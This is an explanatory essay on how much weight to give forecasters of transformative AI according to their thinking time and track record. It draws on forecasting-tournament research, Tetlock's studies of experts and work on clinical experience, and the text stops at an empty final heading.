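# Thinking time and track record in forecasting transformative AI

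## The question and how forecasts are scored

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A person's "timelines" are the probabilities they give to the dates when it might arrive. Company leaders, AI researchers and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and some of them disagree by decades. Some have studied the question for years, while others have excellent records of forecasting elections, wars and prices but have spent only an afternoon or two on AI. A reader who can't study the subject from scratch has to decide how much to trust each of them.

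People who favor forecasters with more thinking time tend to argue that someone who has put thousands of hours into timelines has read the reports, built models and heard most of the objections a newcomer would think of, so it would be surprising if the newcomer's first guess were better. They add that superforecasters (people who earned top scores in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions) have shown skill at something else. The other side replies that people overrate expertise in complex fields. The date of TAI depends on regulation and on how fast firms adopt new tools as well as on the technology, and nobody has a proven record across all of that. It is also somewhat circular to dismiss superforecasters because their reasoning about AI looks naive, since that means using your own views on AI to decide whose views on AI count.

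### Three different claims

Much of this argument goes nowhere because "more hours deserve more weight" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

One version of the question is whether someone who forecasts the date of TAI after 1,000 hours of work is likely to be closer to the truth than someone who does so after five. Testing this would require recording the hours, collecting the forecasts and waiting for the outcome. Hours are rarely recorded, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports them for an eight-week project in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant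 spent 31. Those hours leave out whatever the participants had already read and thought about AI, so we can't tell from them which group had thought longer about the subject. It may not be possible to score the forecasts until 2100.

It can also be a claim about two kinds of forecast made by the same person. Suppose a researcher has thought about TAI for years and gives it a 50% chance by 2040. She has also answered fifty narrow questions, such as whether an AI system would reach a certain score on a certain test by the following December, and spent about an hour on each. Her narrow forecasts have scores, but her TAI forecast, the one we care about, does not. The question is then whether accuracy on the narrow questions is good evidence of accuracy about TAI.

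Nobody has a track record on TAI, so people often use time spent on the question as a stand-in for skill, because it is easy to see. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post, offers model answers for people with no view of their own. In one, the speaker defers to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who wrote a long report on timelines, because "she seems to have thought the most about it". That is an honest answer and may be a sensible policy, but it works only if, among the people one is choosing between, those who have spent more time are also more accurate, which is in doubt. The post also warns that most timelines in circulation may trace back to the same ten or so people. If so, someone who hears one date from thirty acquaintances has much less evidence than it seems.

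Nobody appears to have recorded how long people thought about TAI and then scored those same people's forecasts. Studies compare groups instead, and a label like "domain expert" (someone chosen for knowledge of the subject or work in it) is a poor measure of hours spent on this question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a researcher can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Ten years of that work may include very little thought about when TAI will arrive. The groups also don't divide neatly into people who have spent a long time on the question and people with good forecasting records. 80,000 Hours says that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an extremely good record, has engaged with AI much more deeply than the other superforecasters the review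 covers.

### What counts as transformative AI

The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined TAI roughly as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. TAI is defined by its consequences, so a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify if it changed the world enough.

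In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that AI would have to change the world more than most readers assume to count as transformative. Business writers often announce a "fourth industrial revolution", but they typically mean something far smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change from any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same standard to the AI of its day. It acknowledges that AI was already changing how companies work and could make mass surveillance possible, but places those effects far short of Karnofsky's definition.

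### How a forecast gets a score

The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The original version adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles all of these figures, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version. A forecaster's track record is her scores over many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known.

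Squaring has a useful consequence. Let *p* be the real chance of the event and *q* the probability the forecaster states. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't control the last term, which comes from the randomness of the event itself. The other term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she scores best, on average, by stating what she really believes rather than exaggerating or hedging.

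A good average score depends on two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The following example compares three ways of answering ten questions, five of which turn out "yes".

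| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| 80% on five, of which four happen; 20% on the other five, of which one happens | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% on the same first five; 0% on the other five | No | Yes | 0.20 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question can be perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't show which events are more likely. One who answers only 100% or 0% can separate likely from unlikely events as well as one who answers 80% or 20%, but her overconfidence worsens her score. A Brier score combines calibration and the ability to tell these events apart in a single number. The distinction matters for the dispute about hours because years of reading might make someone better at picking which developments will come without stopping her from saying 95% when she should say 75%.

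### Why TAI forecasts have no scores yet

Forecasts can only be scored against an agreed outcome, and people don't agree on what would count as TAI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the problem to hikers climbing a mountain into a cloud, who can all agree later that they have come out above it but would struggle to say at which step they entered, because the mist thickened gradually. Ord thinks we are already in the mist with AGI, and mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the best current AI should count as AGI. His own threshold for TAI is civilisational change, and his examples include AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress. Those two could easily happen years apart, so a forecaster who was right about one might be wrong about the other.

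Other forecasters use other thresholds, so two people who name different years may be answering different questions. The choice of threshold can matter more than any difference of opinion. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, the typical answer gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when AI could automate every occupation, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079, though an occupation is presumably just a set of tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI that requires general robotic abilities but not novel scientific insight.

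Even if everyone agreed on one definition, forecasts would still be hard to judge because a serious timeline spreads probability over many years. According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent believer in short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by the end of 2028. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050. If 2028 ends without such a system, his 27% will earn a good Brier score of about 0.07, but many people will still say he was wrong.

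Even if the question resolves clearly, the result will be weak evidence of who forecast better, because TAI arrives only once. Suppose the real chance of TAI by some date is 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 10%. By the formula above, their expected scores are 0.24 and 0.49, so the first forecaster is far better. But there is a 40% chance that the date passes without TAI, in which case the first scores 0.36 and the second scores 0.01. A long track record averages out this kind of luck. Asking about 2030, 2031 and 2032 separately hardly helps, because all three answers depend on the same event.

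Tournament organisers get around the problem by asking narrower questions, which experts write so that the answers will be unambiguous and measurable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that this is also a weakness, since clear-cut questions do not capture the mess of real situations. For the arrival of AGI, for instance, one tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that it exists by 2030. Anyone will be able to check the answer, but forecasters are partly predicting what Bostrom will say.

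### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts forecast the same questions from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then in groups of their own type. Organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate and forecast again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

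Many of the questions will stay open for decades, so the organisers could not simply pay for accuracy. They tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted well what other participants would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* sets out a plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve around 2024, 2030 and 2050, which bears directly on whether skill at narrow questions carries over to distant ones. The design is less helpful for the claim about hours, because analysts sorted applicants into experts and others by publication record and work history, not by hours spent thinking about TAI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups "specialists" and "generalists".

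## How effort and past accuracy predict scores in forecasting tournaments

Researchers have measured both the effort and the accuracy of people who answered short-term forecasting questions about world politics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university groups competed to forecast events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greece's debt. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and recorded what they did on its website, so we can check whether those who worked harder scored better.

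### Time spent on each question

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. The tournament had 199 questions over those two years, and the average volunteer tried 121 of them. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and volunteers could change their forecasts until a question closed. The project paid them a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but it showed them their Brier scores and ranked the best on a leaderboard. They averaged 0.30 on the original, doubled version of the Brier score, compared with the 0.53 that someone would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

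Volunteers chose their own questions, so a raw average would have made those who picked easy ones look more accurate. The researchers therefore compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question, and averaged the differences. They then correlated this average with three measures of effort. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Because lower Brier scores are better, a negative correlation means that people who put in more effort on that measure tended to be more accurate.

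Forecasters who put more effort into each question tended to have better scores, where lower is better. Scores had a correlation of −0.30 with deliberation time, meaning how long someone looked at a question before forecasting, and −0.49 with the number of forecasts made per question, which mostly reflects how often someone came back to update their forecast. The correlation with the number of questions attempted was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. The squared correlation gives the share of the variation in scores associated with each measure, which is about 9% for deliberation time and 24% for updating.

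Other factors explain part of the association between deliberation time and accuracy. For example, people the project placed in teams spent longer on each question, and teams were more accurate. When Mellers and colleagues held constant intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and the other measures of effort, the figure for deliberation time shrank to −0.13. The figure for updating barely changed, at −0.45. These are standardised coefficients, so a person whose deliberation time was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.13 standard deviations better than an otherwise similar person with average deliberation time.

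How much time this was is unclear. The paper's text gives a mean of 3.60 minutes, but a table labels the same number as seconds, and the researchers had converted the times to logarithms before averaging them. If 3.6 is the natural logarithm of a number of seconds, the typical time was about 37 seconds. Either way, the effort was far less than thousands of hours. Someone who spent four minutes on each of 121 questions would have spent about eight hours over two years. The recorded times also exclude any reading that people did away from the site.

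The −0.30 is weak evidence about whether long-time students of TAI forecast it better, because it compares people who glanced at a question with people who thought about it for a little while. The fifth minute of thought might improve a forecast far more than the five-thousandth hour, or a hard subject might start to make sense only after several hundred hours. We can't tell which by extrapolating from the first few minutes.

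What people already knew when they joined would be a better measure of their years of reading. The project gave volunteers two tests of current affairs, in which they marked statements such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute" true or false. Scores on these tests correlated with error at −0.18 and −0.20, so better-informed people forecast somewhat more accurately, but they did not spend noticeably more or less time on each question. Knowledge and deliberation seem to have helped separately, and each only modestly.

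Practice may also make up for some lack of raw ability. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated with forecasting error at −0.22 on the first 50 questions but only −0.10 on the last 50, as we would expect if two years of forecasting helped the weaker reasoners catch up. But these forecasters saw their scores every time a question closed, while someone who has spent ten years on TAI timelines has never received a score on the main question.

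### Coming back to a question

Updating had the strongest link to accuracy of any measure of effort. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) separated how often forecasters updated from how much they changed their forecasts each time. It used data from 515 forecasters who worked alone and 481 questions from all four years of the tournament.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then 45%, then 9%. Her update frequency is three, because the first forecast counts but the repeated one does not. Her two changes are 20 and 36 percentage points, so her average update size is 28 points. The average forecaster in the study made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points.

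The best forecasters updated often and in small steps. When Atanasov and colleagues divided people into four groups, those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29 on the doubled scale, and those who made large, infrequent updates had 0.43. The first group had better calibration and discrimination, but about 85% of the gap came from discrimination, the ability to tell which events were likely.

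The frequency and size of forecasters' updates reflected different strengths. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better. They logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so their advantage seems to come from keeping up with events. Forecasters who made small updates had better first forecasts and showed no sign of working harder. They scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

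Small steps were therefore mostly a result of accurate first forecasts. The researchers checked this by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if they had moved 30% less each time, which made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Some effort was also associated with lower accuracy, as people who often returned to a question just to re-enter the same number were slightly less accurate than those who seldom did.

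For TAI, the benefit of frequent updating is a reason to prefer a recent forecast by someone who follows AI closely to one that a similar person made two years ago and has not revisited. It is much less of a reason to prefer the close follower when both make a fresh forecast on the same day. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, frequent updaters lost their advantage, but the link between deliberation time and accuracy remained.

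### Past accuracy against everything else

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared effort, track record and many other measures as predictors of accuracy in the same 515 forecasters. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, then tested how well the person's scores and habits on one half, along with their test results and background, predicted error on the other. The table gives a selection of the results. A positive number means that people with higher values on a measure made larger errors, so the first row shows that people who did badly on one half tended to do badly on the other.

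| Measure | Correlation with error on the other half |
|---|---|
| Error on the first half | 0.74 |
| Distance from the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Average size of updates | 0.45 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.25 |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | 0.13 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Political knowledge | −0.10 |
| Self-rated open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.27 |
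| Update frequency | −0.32 |

Past accuracy was by far the strongest of these predictors. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for about 55% of the variation in later accuracy, compared with about 10% for update frequency. People's ratings of their own expertise did not predict accuracy, and people who described themselves as hard-working and organised did slightly worse. Advanced degrees had zero correlation with accuracy, but everyone in the tournament had a bachelor's degree or was about to get one, so this shows only that further study made no difference among graduates. That fits Tetlock's earlier finding about credentials among political experts.

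Effort remains relevant when a track record is available, though a good record already reflects much of the work that went into it. When Atanasov and colleagues used past accuracy and updating habits together to predict accuracy on new questions, frequent updating still helped, but its coefficient fell by about half, from −0.079 to −0.037. Past accuracy had a coefficient of 0.173.

The 0.74 correlation is close to a best case, because both halves came from the same tournament and largely the same months, and the forecasters had answered an average of 113 questions each. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between one season and the next at about 0.45. That is stronger than the −0.32 for update frequency in the table, but slightly weaker than the −0.49 that Mellers and colleagues found when they measured updating and accuracy on the same questions.

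A shorter record can still be informative. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average. The two groups' scores on the remaining questions stayed about half a standard deviation apart for two years. But a good record doesn't guarantee a good result on any single question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Most good forecasters gave this a low and falling probability, but in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams with training did worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

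Atanasov and Himmelstein also consider what organisers should do when forecasters have no track record. One of their two examples is a public tournament on existential risk with questions lasting up to a hundred years. They expect past accuracy to be of little help at first, because few questions will have closed. They instead favour the second row of the table, a forecaster's distance from the crowd's forecasts. This worked well in the political tournament, where the crowd was usually more accurate than its members. But this measure relies on the crowd not being wrong in a consistent direction, and people disagree about whether that is true for TAI. Someone who correctly expected TAI decades earlier than everyone else would score very badly on this measure until TAI arrived.

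Their review of earlier work includes a few cases that come closer to deep involvement in a subject. Doctors working on a particular clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work. They were slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A researcher's citation record was uncorrelated with accuracy in one medical study and weakly correlated (−0.15) in another. The doctors had presumably spent many more hours on the trial than the observers had, but they may also have wanted it to succeed.

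### Whether the effort causes the accuracy

All of these figures could overstate how much effort improves accuracy, because people who enjoy forecasting probably spend longer on it and may also be good at it for other reasons. Mellers and colleagues suggest that intelligent and well-informed people may have enjoyed the tournament more and therefore done more work. Enjoyment could also have led forecasters to become better informed as they went along. If enjoyment explains most of the correlation, making a bored forecaster spend another hour would do very little for their accuracy.

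Experiments can separate these explanations, and the Good Judgment Project ran several. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some received no training. Others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine different scenarios or to reason about probabilities. The probability course taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing other people's forecasts, or to join a team that discussed the questions online.

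Both kinds of training improved accuracy in the first year, and the probability course did so again in the second. In the first year, forecasts made in a question's first week had average Brier scores of 0.44 for untrained people working alone, 0.40 for those who had taken the probability course, and 0.35 for trained people in teams. By the last week, the scores had fallen to 0.31, 0.29 and 0.19. People were assigned to groups at random, so each group should have had its share of enthusiasts, and keenness can't explain these differences.

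Atanasov and colleagues estimate that about an hour of training gave a benefit of 8 to 10% in each of the four seasons. They calculate that this matched the advantage of scoring 1.5 standard deviations higher on fluid intelligence.

Greater effort does not seem to explain all of the benefit of training. Trained forecasters updated about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance, and their updates were about 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent updates account for around 17% of the benefit of training, though the true figure could be zero, and that smaller updates account for around 29%. Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork still helped after accounting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. In the first year, people with training attempted fewer questions than people without it.

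So most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking differently. This suggests that how someone spends their time matters at least as much as how many hours they spend. Forecasters' written explanations provide some support for this, though only as a correlation. In two samples that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, writing more words correlated with lower error (−0.12 and −0.22), and mentioning comparable past cases correlated more strongly (−0.18 and −0.32). A researcher could spend a thousand hours on a detailed model of AI progress without checking how similar predictions had turned out.

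The team experiment comes closest to testing the effect of time. Being in a team led people to spend longer on each question, and Mellers and colleagues estimate that this extra time accounts for roughly a quarter of the teams' advantage. But team members also shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning, and some of the extra time may have been spent reading what a teammate had found. None of these experiments told one group to spend five minutes on a question and another to spend five hours, which would test the effect of time directly.

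After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. In the second year, these superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and attempted 95 questions, while ordinary teams made 1.6 forecasts per question and attempted 61. The superforecasters' first-week Brier score was 0.25, compared with about 0.39 for ordinary teams. They had more ability, did far more work and had better colleagues, and without random assignment we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. They built their record through a great deal of work, not quick guesses, which matters when someone compares a superforecaster's "few hours" on TAI with a specialist's thousands.

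### Forecasting the results of an experiment

People who follow the news have an advantage in tournaments about politics. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked forecasters to predict the results of an experiment, where following the news could not help. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task for points under 18 conditions, including different rates of pay, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. Forecasters saw the average result for three conditions and predicted the other 15. The forecasters included 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, as well as students and 762 online workers.

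The experts took 21 minutes on average. Among online workers, those who took longer were clearly more accurate. Among the students and experts, accuracy rose with time up to about the middle of the range, then levelled off or fell. Some of the slowest people had probably left the survey open while doing something else, so the fall may not mean much.

DellaVigna and Pope also measured how accurately people ranked the fifteen conditions. People who finished in five minutes or less ranked them less accurately. Beyond five minutes, there was no obvious benefit from taking longer, and the experts who took longer did significantly worse.

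The researchers then tried to increase effort by recruiting another 250 online workers and offering each of them up to $5 for accuracy. In the original group, only two workers, chosen at random, could win a bonus, of up to $100. The better-paid group was no more accurate. It is unclear whether the money did not make people try harder or trying harder did not help.

Past accuracy predicted scores much better than effort did, even when it consisted of a single forecast. One of the fifteen conditions paid workers 4 cents for every 100 points. Forecasters already knew the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so they could work out a sensible answer. Online workers whose forecasts for this condition were 100 points closer to the truth were, on average, about 31 points closer on the others. The figure was 24 points for students and only 9.5 for experts.

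DellaVigna and Pope used that one forecast, along with measures such as time taken and confidence, to select the most promising 20% of online workers. Individual online workers missed by 272 points on average, and individual experts by 175. But the average of the selected workers' forecasts missed by only 73 points, compared with 95 for the average of all the experts' forecasts.

They could not do the same with the experts, because no subset they selected did better than the whole group. Their explanation is that the online workers varied widely in skill, so one good answer revealed a lot about a worker's skill, while the experts were more alike and the differences in their scores were mostly luck. A short record can separate careful people from careless ones, but ranking people who are all careful takes a much longer one. The people on both sides of the dispute about TAI are mostly careful,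 so a handful of results is unlikely to settle it.

Experts who were more senior, more cited, or had written a paper on the topic did not forecast better than other experts. The experts had expected the fifteen most-cited among them to do better than the rest, but if anything those fifteen did worse. Individual experts still had much smaller errors than individual online workers, who often guessed too low across all fifteen conditions. The two groups were about equally good at saying which conditions would work best, so the experts' advantage was in knowing roughly how large the numbers should be. Forecasting TAI also requires that kind of knowledge, because predicting a date means estimating how long developments will take as well as their order.

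### Giving the same AI forecaster more to do

Researchers can separate the effect of effort from the forecaster's ability when the forecaster is software, which is never fully possible with people. They can run the same system on the same question with more or less research and see what changes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model research a question independently, choosing each search based on what they have already found, and each copy produces a probability. Another model then looks for disagreements between the copies, runs further searches to resolve them and gives a combined forecast, which a statistical formula then adjusts.

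The parts of the system correspond closely to three things that extra hours might do for a human forecaster. The extra hours might add information, reduce noise (error that varies from one judgment to the next and shrinks when you average), or reduce bias (error that is consistently in the same direction).

Alur and colleagues report that their model forecast far better when it chose its own searches than when it was given a fixed set of articles. A model that searches for news about a past event may find an article that reveals the outcome, which would make search look more useful than it is. The researchers built a filter to catch such leaks and also tested the system on prediction markets that were still open, where no article could reveal the outcome. On those markets, the full system had a Brier score of 0.10, and removing search worsened the score to about 3.6 times that.

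Averaging a model's runs removed much of the noise in its forecasts. A single run could miss a key fact or settle on the wrong base rate, and Alur and colleagues needed many runs to reach the top level of accuracy. Taking the mean worked very well. Asking a model to judge all the forecasts and produce a final number took more work and gave substantially worse results, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. This extra step helped only when the model also looked up facts to resolve the disagreements.

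Averaging many runs of a language model doesn't remove bias. Language models tend to hedge, so an event with a real chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%, and a hundred forecasts of around 60% still average around 60%. Alur and colleagues addressed this with a formula that moves every forecast away from 50%. One simple version doubles the logarithm of the odds, which turns 60% (odds of 3 to 2) into 69% (odds of 9 to 4). The complete system scored about 0.108 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score of about 0.111.

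This result may not carry over to people, who do more with a thousand hours than run extra searches and average the results. The questions were also ones that news coverage could help answer. But the example shows that extra work can greatly improve a forecast and still leave an error that more of the same work would never remove. The researchers could measure the hedging because they could compare the forecasts with known answers, which nobody has for the arrival of TAI.

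## What years of experience in a field add

Most forecasters in those tournaments spent minutes on each question. Someone who has studied TAI for ten years is more like a doctor or a diplomat who has spent a career in one field. Psychologists have tested whether careers like these make people's judgments more accurate.

### Political experts and their rivals

The best-known test is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project. Over about twenty years, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. Most had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their specialties for more than twelve years. On a typical question, experts divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election.

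Tetlock compared these specialists with "dilettantes", meaning experts answering questions outside their own fields, who followed the news but had not studied the subject. He also compared them with Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and an imaginary chimp that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

In Tetlock's study, specialists forecast about as accurately as dilettantes. According to Collins's detailed review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the specialists barely beat random guessing, and those with more years of experience were no more accurate than those with fewer. Simple extrapolation beat them, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a lot.

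But the undergraduates in Tetlock's study did far worse than the experts, so some knowledge clearly helped. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's conclusion that we reach "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think that people who publish in top journals interpret emerging events better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*. If the same is true of AI, a newcomer's first weeks of reading help a great deal, and a tenth year in the field adds very little. The study doesn't show how much knowledge a forecaster needs before the returns diminish in a more technical subject.

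The study may have been hard on experts. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock asked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers, which helped random guessing because it could never land on an absurd answer, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. The experts were also filling in a survey with nothing at stake. Despite their years in the field, they probably answered many questions off the top of their heads, perhaps in a minute each. A TAI specialist may have spent years on the question we are asking.

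Tetlock thinks many readers drew too harsh a lesson about experts from his book. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that ignoring experts completely is dangerous.

### Fame, confidence and style of thinking

The experts' most consistent fault was overconfidence. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that events they considered about 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. More famous experts tended to be more overconfident. Atanasov and Himmelstein list a correlation of 0.33 between overconfidence and fame, and Tetlock measured fame by how often people advised governments, consulted or appeared in the media. Experts who thought their expertise was more relevant were only slightly better calibrated (a correlation of −0.09 with calibration error), and self-rated expertise was similarly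 uninformative in the later tournament.

The link with fame could arise because television producers prefer guests who sound certain, or because people become more certain after years of being asked for their opinion. Either way, a TAI forecaster's prominence is a poor reason to trust them. Prominence is also easy to confuse with thinking time, because the people who have worked on the question longest are often well known.

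Style of thinking did separate good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones and tolerate contradictions. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they were better at changing their minds. Tetlock used the odds each expert had stated beforehand to calculate how much that expert should have changed their beliefs after a surprise. Foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs only 19%. This result may not be very general, though, since scores on a similar questionnaire in the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy.

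Tetlock also found a case where extra thinking made forecasts worse. He asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%. He then asked them to consider many detailed routes to each outcome, involving elections, referendums and recessions, and to give a probability for each. The total rose to an average of 158%, and to 209% among foxes. Each story seemed plausible once they had imagined it. When the foxes cut their numbers back to 100%, they did not return to their original forecasts, and they ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. People who think about TAI for a living spend a lot of time on detailed scenarios, so they may be especially prone to this mistake.

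### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Nearly all the results in Tetlock's 2005 book came from questions that closed within five years. He had also asked a few people about the next 25 years, but he couldn't finish scoring their forecasts until 2022. Yet the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote, in an introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, that the 2005 book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be more or less impossible.

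*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic.

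Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Most of their advantage came from better distinguishing countries that would build a bomb from those that would not. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for others, so they were not simply raising the alarm more often. On borders, however, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

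This is probably the best evidence that experience in a field can help with distant forecasts, but there isn't much of it. Only fifteen participants counted as proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the result depends heavily on how people rated those three countries. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

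Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to do well where they could find out how accurate their forecasts were. That doesn't obviously explain the gap, because new nuclear powers appear too rarely for anyone to learn much from them. Another possible explanation is that a bomb requires reactors or centrifuges that take years to build, and specialists know which countries have them. Borders depend more on wars and political bargains, which can happen suddenly.

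TAI has something in common with both. Training a large AI system requires chips, power and money, and people who follow the industry can see those being assembled years ahead. Whether the system then transforms the economy depends on employers, voters and governments. On this evidence we should expect specialists to have a larger advantage in forecasting the training of large systems than in forecasting their economic effects.

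### Clinicians and doctors

Politics might be unusually hard to learn, so it helps to look at a profession whose members make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined decades of studies of psychologists and other mental health clinicians. The studies compared the accuracy of 4,607 clinicians' judgments with how much training or clinical experience they had.

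The average effect of experience was *d* = 0.12, which is the gap between the average scores of the more and less experienced groups divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. A follow-up covering research from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, found nearly the same effect, 0.16 (margin of error 0.05 to 0.26). Experience did help, which many researchers had doubted, but by much less than most clinicians believed.

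Results for physicians are more discouraging. A systematic review of clinical experience and the quality of health care found only one study, 2% of the total, in which doctors with more years in practice did better on every outcome. It concluded that long-serving doctors may be at risk of giving worse care. Those doctors also trained longest ago, so some of the decline may come from outdated knowledge rather than experience itself. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues note in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* that accumulated cases help doctors recognise patterns quickly and accurately but can also harm their judgment.

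Outdated knowledge is a bigger worry in AI than in medicine. Someone who reached 5,000 hours by 2015 spent them on systems very different from today's. Adding up hours counts those hours the same as hours spent last year.

### More information and more confidence

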